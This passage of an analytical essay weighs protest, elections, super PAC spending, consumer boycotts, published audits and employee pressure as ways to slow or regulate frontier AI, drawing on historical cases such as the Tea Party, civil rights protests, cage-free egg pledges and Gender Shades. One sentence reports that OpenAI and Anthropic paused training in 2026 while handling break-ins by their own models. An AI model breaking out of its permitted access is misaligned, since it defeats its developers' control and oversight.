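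The estimate of a dozen votes per protester depends on the assumption that rain affected politics only by keeping people at home. Rain may also have made those who came less enthusiastic or discouraged reporters from covering the protests. Local newspapers in rainy areas ran about one fewer article on the Tea Party that week. The comparison between dry and rainy places does not depend on this assumption. When the researchers repeated the analysis with rain on other dates from 1980 to 2008, none of those dates produced as large a cumulative effect.

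But a movement that wins elections can still fail to stop the law it most opposes. Congress passed Barack Obama's health care law in March 2010, eleven months after the Tea Party rallies. Tea Party supporters could also vote for Republicans, whereas AI safety has supporters and opponents in both parties, so it is less clear which candidates would gain votes from larger protests.

### Violence and radical flanks

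The effect of a protest also depends on whether the protesters are violent. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. It compared their timing with news coverage, speeches in Congress and polls, and their location with votes in nearby counties. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. For violent protests, Wasow used differences in rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King. He estimates that the violence moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and probably decided that year's presidential election for Richard Nixon.

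Wasow traces the difference to news coverage. Civil rights leaders often planned protests for the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening broadcasts. They chose Selma, Alabama, for their voting rights campaign partly because it was close to television stations in Montgomery. Coverage tended to be about rights when police or white mobs attacked peaceful marchers, and about disorder when protesters started the violence. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. By August 1967, after riots in several cities, about 41% named crime and disorder.

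These estimates may not transfer well to other periods. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial tension in the 1960s was near its peak for the century, and that the destruction was far greater than in recent unrest. Violence also has not always produced a backlash. Enos and two colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot moved voters towards the liberal side on some education ballot measures.

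Wasow's results suggest that a violent wing harms its own cause. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg reported a more favourable effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments, 2,772 participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the first group's tactics and aims varied. In the experiment on climate change, the first group either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Its aim was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year.

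Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them but raised support for the moderate group. Average support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, and from 5.01 to 5.25, on a different scale, in an earlier experiment on animal rights. Both increases are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants seemed to find the moderates less extreme by comparison and to identify with them more. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. If that holds for AI, a peaceful campaign to ban the technology would not by itself make a campaign for safety audits more popular.

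Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured this result. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easy to see. Outside an experiment, a movement's opponents can tell the public that its moderates and radicals are the same people, and the moderates may then lose support. Participants also did not vote or read hostile news coverage, the main ways violence did damage in Wasow's study. A moderate group could therefore become slightly more popular while its movement loses an election.

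### Why the 3.5% rule does not apply

Campaigners often cite the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that, in a set of historical campaigns, none failed once at least 3.5% of the population was taking part at its peak. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had collected campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. In the United States today, 3.5% of the population would be about 12 million people. The New York march of 1982 drew about 0.4% of the US population.

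Chenoweth has since described the figure as a rule of thumb about past campaigns and identified exceptions, including an uprising in Bahrain. The figure is also partly circular, because people are more willing to join a campaign that already looks likely to win.

Applying the threshold to technology policy has a more basic problem. Governments fall when soldiers, police and officials stop obeying orders, and a very large crowd makes that more likely because it includes their friends and relatives. A company that trains AI models depends on engineers, investors, chips and electricity, and millions of people can march without interrupting any of these. A legislature can also give a crowd only part of what it wants, as the House did in 1983 when it passed the freeze resolution and then voted to fund the MX missile.

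A safety law also does not require anything like 3.5% of the population to protest. Congress passed the 1962 drug law without a mass march, while the nuclear freeze won majorities in nine states and still did not become national policy.

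## The campaigns to slow AI and the 2026 elections

Most groups that protest against frontier AI want pacing, which means deliberately slowing, pausing or capping its development. Many Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but the groups' largest marches have drawn only hundreds of people. A separate and much larger opposition has formed against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. These opponents won nearly every local vote on data centres in November 2026, on the same day that Democrats won control of Congress.

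### The protest groups

PauseAI, founded in 2023, campaigns for a pause in the development of frontier AI. Holly Elmore, who founded and runs its American branch, says activists are trying to connect the public with lawmakers. According to the Los Angeles Times article *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*, the branch wants work on "the most dangerous AI systems" to stop until their builders can prove them safe. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Its demonstrations have been small; one in London in summer 2025 drew a few dozen people.

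Stop AI, which started in the San Francisco area in 2024, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's office. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an activist's alleged threat. The activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

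Michael Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, attended a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. In 2025 he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office, and a few other activists fasted in the Bay Area and India. He told Transformer that protesters put pressure on a company by coming every day and "actually being annoying". He later founded Stop the AI Race, which wants companies to stop training new models and governments to sign a treaty on catastrophic risks. In July 2026 hundreds of people marched to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with these demands. The group also began picketing Anthropic's headquarters and said it would return every day until it got what it wanted.

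In Britain, Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. They want citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate, to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops. In early 2026 Pull the Plug and PauseAI led the biggest AI protest Britain had seen, a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimates that 300 people were there at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards.

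Irreplaceable has broader backing: climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched it in the United States in August 2026. On 20 October it organised a walkout across 50 cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, the AI industry's home city, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). That was only one site, so the count is weak evidence of national turnout. In December Irreplaceable started a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze and costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation.

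The group's timetable is slower than that demand suggests. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets aside 2027 for agreeing on a federal programme with unions, consumer groups and others. In 2028 the group would press candidates to endorse it, and in 2029 a new president and Congress would act, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. The dates imply that Irreplaceable expects little federal action while Trump is president.

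None of the five groups appears to have won a concession from a company or government. The closest candidates are the pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, a few weeks after protesters marched to both companies. But the companies were dealing with break-ins by their own models, and the pauses soon ended. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill is not law, but it puts the protesters' demand on the agenda in Congress.

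### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, instead reported that 43 of 44 measures passed, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 approvals.

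Common Dreams also describes how one of these campaigns worked. In 2025 a company proposed a $900 million data centre in Upper Sandusky, Ohio. Residents filled public meetings and questioned officials until the company withdrew its zoning request. Then they worked with lawyers from a statewide group, Conserve Ohio, on an amendment to the city's charter that would prohibit data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts. They needed 212 valid signatures to put it on the ballot. Election officials accepted only 192 of the first 301, so residents collected more just before the deadline and finished with 229. More than 76% of voters approved the amendment.

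The people of Upper Sandusky had two advantages over the groups outside OpenAI's office. They were objecting to a particular building near their homes, and the law let them put the question to a local vote. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures across the country began as citizens' initiatives. The United States has no national referendum, so a freeze on frontier AI would have to go through Congress.

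Voters' reasons were mostly local too. In Ohio they talked about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials' secrecy about projects, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Capital B traces much of the national opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from an xAI facility. These complaints would apply equally to data centres used for other purposes, such as streaming films. Still, people who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose a local data centre, while those who think it will help society are more open to one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

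The measures are a weak way to slow AI. Many apply only to projects above a certain size or for a limited period, such as 180 days. WVXU expects most Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. National Law Review suggests that owners of existing data centres could charge higher rents because the new limits protect them from competition. Refusing a data centre also does not affect how a developer tests its models.

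### How much AI had to do with the Democratic victory

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Some winners had made data centres a main issue in their campaigns. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator he defeated "the face of data centers". Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising a moratorium on building data centres.

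People who say AI influenced the election usually cite NBC's exit poll, in which 23% of voters called it a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major one. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the question as being about data centres, whereas most other reports say "AI and data centers". With either wording, a voter worried about electricity bills could give the same answer as one worried about human extinction. Voters could evidently also give several issues this rating, since The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections* reports that nearly nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor.

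AI ranked much lower when pollsters made voters choose their top issues. Xu, Tang and Smedley (2026), in *The Receipts*, asked 3,000 midterm voters for the five issues that mattered most to their vote. Inflation and the cost of living came first with 60%, followed by jobs and the economy with 39% and healthcare with 34%. AI was not among the leading issues. Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

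Democrats also benefited from many other issues. Most voters thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration enforcement had gone too far and military action against Iran had been a mistake, according to CBS News (2026). *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters in which about four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to Trump.

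These polls cannot show how many seats would have gone the other way if nobody had cared about data centres. That would require comparing candidates who campaigned on the subject with similar ones who did not. Single races are also hard to interpret. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had turned against data centres himself and announced that the state would stop issuing permits, yet he still lost to Hinojosa. Voters may not have believed him, or they may have been voting on something else.

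The election may still affect AI policy, because legislators who think AI decided votes may work on it even if they overestimate how many. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April 2026 only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among the three most important issues for voters. By November, Casar was calling the results an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake in American politics, and more than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

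### Money for and against regulation

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily to influence AI regulation. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light national rules to replace state ones. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's method of raising a very large fund, using some of it to punish a few opponents, and spending the rest to support allies and potential allies in both parties.

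Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, created Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

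NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending and results shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
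| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* summarises a WIRED analysis which found that Leading the Future lost most of its competitive races. The network spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors opposed, after it had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

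Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written the state's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress in a crowded Democratic primary. In November 2025 Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had helped Bores by drawing attention to him. But he lost in June 2026, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much on his behalf. One primary isn't enough to tell whether the money caused his defeat. Part of the aim was to deter other legislators from sponsoring similar laws, and they may now hesitate to do so.

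His defeat also hurt Leading the Future. The loss mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written state AI laws in California and Colorado. It did worse with Republicans. Several of those it supported lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

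Both networks did most of their spending in the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) recounts an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races as of late October. The Intercept's explanation is that the industry pulled back once it saw how the public felt about AI. Leading the Future said instead that money has more effect in a primary, where it can make an unknown candidate familiar and influence their approach to AI policy.

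Opponents of regulation may need access to only a few dozen senators to stop or weaken a law, so they do not have to win many races. Supporters need a large coalition, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, and Democrats will have 56. Trump could also veto any bill that passes.

### The dispute over building a movement

People who want AI safety laws disagree about whether a mass movement would help. Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest, argued in 2025 that most advocacy had been run by experts, moved slowly and had little connection to public feeling. Transformer's coverage of the report describes some of what this "inside game" achieved. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some transparency from developers, but Trump rescinded it. The EU's AI Act included testing and transparency requirements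 that safety advocates had supported, but by late 2025 the EU was preparing to delay and weaken the act. A government can drop such rules with little political risk if few voters know they exist.

Elmore, of PauseAI US, also thinks that politicians need to hear from the public, because they are under pressure to seem in favour of innovation. She has acknowledged that it is hard to recruit protesters, saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

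In September 2025, the writer and researcher Anton Leicht argued against a mass movement. He expected simplistic messages to dominate it and fill the policy debate with unworkable or misguided proposals. He also thought serious organisations would suffer from association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, gave data centres' water use as an example of a subject where the two sides cannot agree on the facts.

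The events of 2026 support Leicht's worry about the message. One sign outside OpenAI's office in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Marchers in London often brought up the environment and the arts, and those Transformer asked about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had not been following it. Irreplaceable plans to recruit people who are angry about electricity bills, layoffs and what AI is doing to children. The public's clearest victories of the year were limits on data center construction.

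But broad public anger has not displaced expert proposals. AP lists independent evaluation of frontier models and federal safety standards among the leading ideas in Congress. Some politicians combine opposition to data centres with concern about frontier AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, spoke out against data centres and also proposed an independent AI safety agency and a ban on superintelligence.

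Supporters of a movement fear polarisation too. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, wants to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue in the United States, as climate change did. In late 2025 nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A year later most Republican voters still opposed a data centre in their area. But the parties' leaders had moved further apart, as many Democrats campaigned against the technology companies and Trump defended them. If that continues, legislation will be harder to pass, since even a bill backed by all 56 Democratic senators needs four Republican votes.

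There is less evidence about how a movement's fringe can harm it. The threat that closed OpenAI's offices in 2025 shows that one person can link a whole movement to violence, and PauseAI's ban on illegal activity binds only its own members. Scripps News has also reported arrests and threats in community disputes over data centres. How these incidents affected support for AI safety is unknown, and the research on radical flanks is mixed. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but Rogers's organisation credits it with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes. Blocking roads is very different from threatening to hurt people, so the example offers little reassurance about the effects of violence.

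Polls suggest that there is a large constituency for slower AI development. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower progress. The question measured whether people would accept delay in exchange for rules, not whether they wanted a freeze. A year later, most Americans also told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but people can hold that opinion without letting it decide their vote. The opponents of data centres had voters who cared enough to collect signatures and turn up, but the campaigns against frontier AI have not yet shown that they have such voters.

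Expert lobbying has had some success. California, New York and the European Union adopted rules for frontier AI without a mass movement behind them. Social Change Lab's argument is stronger for keeping such rules than for winning them, because voters who care about a law can punish politicians who abandon it.

Building that kind of support can take a long time. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes encouragement from the British campaign against slavery, which combined parliamentary lobbying with popular pressure. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, 20 years after the campaign's organisers formed their committee. Irreplaceable has set itself a deadline of 2030.

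## Pressure on companies from campaigners, customers and published tests

Campaigners who cannot win a legislative majority for a safety law often go to companies instead, because a company can change its practices as soon as its managers decide to. A pressure campaign is an organised effort to make a company change by threatening its sales, reputation, staffing or share price.

In the simplest model, a company concedes when its expected loss from resisting is greater than the cost of conceding. The expected loss is the probability that the campaign succeeds multiplied by the damage it would then do. If managers see a 30% chance that a campaign will cost them $100 million, their expected loss is $30 million. To avoid that loss, they would publish a safety report that costs $10 million, but they would not delay a product at a cost of $2 billion. At the same odds, the campaign would have to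 threaten about $6.7 billion of damage to justify the delay.

Managers also have to consider whether conceding will end the pressure. If the $10 million report only lowers the chance of damage from 30% to 25%, it saves an expected $5 million, which is less than it costs, so it is not worth publishing. This is why experienced campaigners make one specific demand and stop when they get it.

### What protest costs a company

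Scholars usually hold that marches, boycotts and similar tactics work mainly by disrupting an organisation's resources and routines (King, 2011). In the 1960 sit-ins in Greensboro, North Carolina, for example, Black students sat at segregated lunch counters and regular customers stayed away. A Woolworth's manager put the store's losses at about $200,000. Woolworth's and other stores then agreed to integrate.

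Most protests disrupt much less than that. Brayden King and another sociologist, Sarah Soule, studied whether investors react to them anyway. For 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990, all reported in the *New York Times*, they compared the company's share price with what its past performance would predict. From 20 days before the protest to five days after it, the shares did about 1% worse than predicted. When they excluded the 68 protests that coincided with other corporate news, such as an acquisition or a lawsuit, the shortfall was 0.4%, and the statistical evidence for it was borderline.

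The subject of the protest mattered more than its size. Share prices fell about 4 percentage points further when protesters raised labour issues and about 5.5 points further when they raised consumer issues. Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further drop of 0.1 percentage points. King and Soule found no clear effect from the number of protesters or from an accompanying boycott.

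Most of their 26-day window comes before the protest, so some of the fall may be due to whatever the protesters were angry about. A fall in the share price also doesn't show that the company gave way. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, separates concrete concessions from symbolic ones. One of her examples is Fruit of the Loom, which lost $50 million in sales in 2009 during a boycott over a factory it had closed in Honduras. Students had persuaded dozens of universities to stop licensing clothes made by its Russell Athletic brand, which is much easier than organising thousands of separate shoppers. The company agreed that November to rehire the workers.

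### Cage-free eggs: counting kept promises

Campaigns against battery cages for hens are useful evidence because somebody has counted their results. Animal welfare groups typically start by privately asking a food company to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If it refuses, they run advertisements, protest at its shops and contact its executives and investors until it makes a public pledge. They then approach its competitors.

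More than 2,700 companies have made such pledges, according to *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat* (2025) by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds this work. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from about 13% to 45% in a decade, and in Britain it rose from 50% to 82%. The movement had fewer than a thousand full-time advocates worldwide.

By July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free egg pledges due in 2024 or earlier, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025). That figure counts a small restaurant chain and a huge supermarket equally, and it leaves out the many pledges that came due in 2025. Walmart, Kroger and Target backed away from theirs. Kroger had promised in 2016 to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025. Its target is now 70% by 2030, according to The Humane League (2026), which started a new campaign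 against the company in May.

The concession model explains much of this. In 2016 a pledge cost Kroger almost nothing and ended an immediate threat. When the deadline arrived, Kroger had to compare the cost of changing what it stocked with the damage campaigners could do if it broke its promise. A pledge with a distant deadline is therefore easy to win, but campaigners must still be strong enough when the deadline arrives to make the company keep it.

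The companies blamed prices, customers and a shortage of eggs. But Open Philanthropy found that cage-free eggs cost American producers only 19 cents more per dozen. In Chicago, Target charged $4.69 for its cheapest cage-free dozen and $2.99 for a caged dozen. In neighbouring Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, its cage-free eggs were $2.99. Under a law like Michigan's, no shop can sell the cheaper caged eggs, so no chain has to fear losing customers to a competitor that does.

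Such laws also make it harder to judge the campaigns. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* cautions that companies may have made some of their pledges because of legislation. Ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, and the European Union has banned the barest type of cage since 2012. The same groups often lobbied for the laws, so it is hard to separate the effects of the laws from those of the campaigns.

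### How Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) food in Europe went further than any of these, because it ended with governments refusing to approve new crops. Activists had questioned the technology since the 1980s, when most Europeans knew nothing about it. Europe had almost no rules on it until 1990.

The mood changed after several unrelated events. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". GM crops reached the European market that year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Officials had assured the public that beef was safe, and now similar officials were saying the same about modified soya.

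Environmental and consumer groups, farmers and religious organisations expanded their protests in these years. The protests were small but photogenic. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters, and others demonstrated naked at the World Food Summit. Press coverage became more frequent and more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

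Monsanto, the American company that led the market, resisted the pressure and spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. Supermarkets gave in more readily. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products, and the major chains had followed by the spring of 1999.

Supermarkets had little to lose by dropping GM soya, because few customers would complain and some might leave a chain that kept it. The early GM crops tolerated weedkiller or resisted insects, which helped farmers but gave shoppers a slightly lower price at best. Europeans were more willing to accept the same techniques in medicine, where they could see a benefit to patients.

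The campaigners also had allies in office. Green parties had joined the governments of France, Germany and Italy, and some Christian Democrats were sympathetic. European rules let these allies act without waiting for the whole EU. From 1997 several countries banned crops that the EU had approved. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the rules became stricter, and they had enough votes to do it. Companies now faced different rules in different countries, so they had a reason to accept stricter common rules.

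The resulting moratorium lasted several years, and the EU tightened its labelling rules. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Harrison ranks the moratorium among the larger effects of protest, though the beef scandal and the Greens in government also helped. The campaign's success does not show that the campaigners were right about the risk. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that the GM foods on sale were more dangerous to health than conventional ones.

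### Gender Shades: pressure from a published test

Researchers can put pressure on a company without a mass campaign by testing its product and publishing the results. The best-studied example in AI is Gender Shades, in which the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. About 45% were women and 46% had darker skin, whereas darker-skinned people made up as little as 5% of some existing test sets. They ran the photographs through services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, as any paying developer could, so they did not need access to the companies' code. All three services made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

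They sent each company the results in December 2017 without naming the other firms, and published the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table shows the gap between each service's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

| Company | New version released after | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
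|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 days | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 189 days | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 190 days | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

The companies had not seen the test photographs, so they could not simply have trained their software on them. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's service misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and the service from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%. This suggests that naming a company made a difference. But nobody had tested the Amazon and Kairos services in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Their overall error rates in 2018, 8.7% and 6.6%, were close to Microsoft's before the audit.

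Raji and Buolamwini think naming several rivals together helped, because each could see that a competitor might fix the problem first. The fix was also cheap and improved the product. Withholding facial recognition from police would cost the companies more, and they did not do so until June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. IBM then left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police.

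### Campaigns against frontier developers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised governments that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report on 25 March 2025, calling the model experimental. It published a short report in mid-April, which outside experts criticised for lacking detail, and took more than a month to provide fuller results.

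PauseAI made this its main complaint against Google. In June, it staged a mock trial of the company at a small protest outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August, 60 British MPs and peers signed a letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

The protest and the letter could not have caused the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, because Google had published it before either. They could only have influenced later releases. In November 2025 Google did release Gemini 3 Pro with a safety report and a separate account of its tests for dangerous capabilities. By then, however, the EU's obligations for general-purpose models had begun, and California had passed a law that would require developers to publish such information from January, so Google had reason to report promptly even if it had ignored the letter.

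Hunger strikers made larger demands in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop trying to build ever more powerful AI. Michael Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind, asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that he would halt frontier development if the other main developers did too. Neither company did what the strikers asked. In January 2026 Hassabis told an interviewer in Davos that he would probably support a pause if every company and country joined it. This was close to what Trazzi had wanted, but it did not commit Google to anything, and Hassabis had long said that he would prefer slower development.

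Consumers had a clearer effect in 2026, though more over military contracts and politics than safety testing. Early that year, a campaign called QuitGPT began asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It first complained that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump, and that the American immigration agency was using OpenAI's technology.

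The campaign grew suddenly at the end of February. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to end its dealings with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The next day Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the usual rate, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the country. QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants, including people who had only signed up or shared the campaign.

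OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days, the company added wording to the contract against domestic surveillance of Americans, but it kept the contract. Its own employees were also objecting at the time, so the change cannot be attributed to the boycott alone.

If a million people stop paying $20 a month, OpenAI loses $240 million a year, which is easily enough to make new contract wording worthwhile. Many of the customers who left, however, went to Claude, whereas European shoppers who objected to GM soya did not want it from any supermarket. A boycott that moves customers from one frontier developer to another can influence how developers behave without reducing the money that goes into frontier AI.

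### Could a campaign slow frontier AI?

Jamie Harris, who has studied the strategies of the animal movement and other social movements, argues that AI safety groups should adopt corporate campaigns because such campaigns have worked in many industries. There are few frontier developers, so they are easy to compare in public. They compete for scarce staff as well as customers, and several present themselves as the responsible choice, so an accusation of carelessness can hurt them.

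Critics reply that a frontier developer would lose far more by pausing than from any campaign. A food company that drops caged eggs can still sell other eggs, but a developer that stops training new models may lose its customers and investors to a rival. Developers may also be less sensitive to lost sales than seed companies were, because investors are paying for the expected earnings of future models. If a pause costs $2 billion, even a campaign that was certain to take $240 million a year from the company would need more than eight years to match that loss.

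The critics are right about a long pause by one company acting alone. Their argument does not apply to smaller demands, such as publishing safety reports promptly or giving outside testers access, where Harris's comparison with other industries is reasonable. The companies' own safety frameworks contain many promises of this size, and campaigners can track which ones each company has kept, as the animal groups do with promises about eggs.

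A pause hurts a company less if it is short, as OpenAI's was in September 2026, or if competitors pause too. Trazzi sought a promise to pause if everyone else does. Such a promise requires little of a company today, so it may not last, just as Kroger's pledge didn't last.

Companies have abandoned expensive projects under pressure, but usually because a government changed what they stood to gain or lose. The Long Island Lighting Company spent about $6 billion on a nuclear power station at Shoreham, New York. Local people had mostly favoured the plan until protesters, helped by the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, shifted the debate to safety and evacuation. In 1983 Suffolk County refused to take part in an evacuation plan, which the plant needed for its licence. The company agreed in 1989 to give up the finished station, and the state let it recover most of the cost through its customers'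 electricity bills.

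## Employees acting together

Engineers who refuse to work on a product may leave a company unable to make it at all, whereas a boycott reduces the company's revenue. Managers fear a refusal more when the staff are hard to replace. According to a newspaper report that Belfield cites, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in 2018 because companies could not find enough of them. A researcher who leaves also takes knowledge of unfinished work, often to a competitor. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive.

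Employees also learn about a contract or a worrying test result before the public does, and they can tell whether a manager's explanation of it is true. AI researchers share a professional culture, go to the same few conferences and use each other's published code, so an objection that starts at one company can spread quickly to others.

A company may come under this pressure before anyone resigns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks recruits who were attracted by some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, likes the idea but points out that candidates know Anthropic wants people who fit its culture, so they may exaggerate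 how much the practice mattered to them.

### Belfield's conditions in 2026

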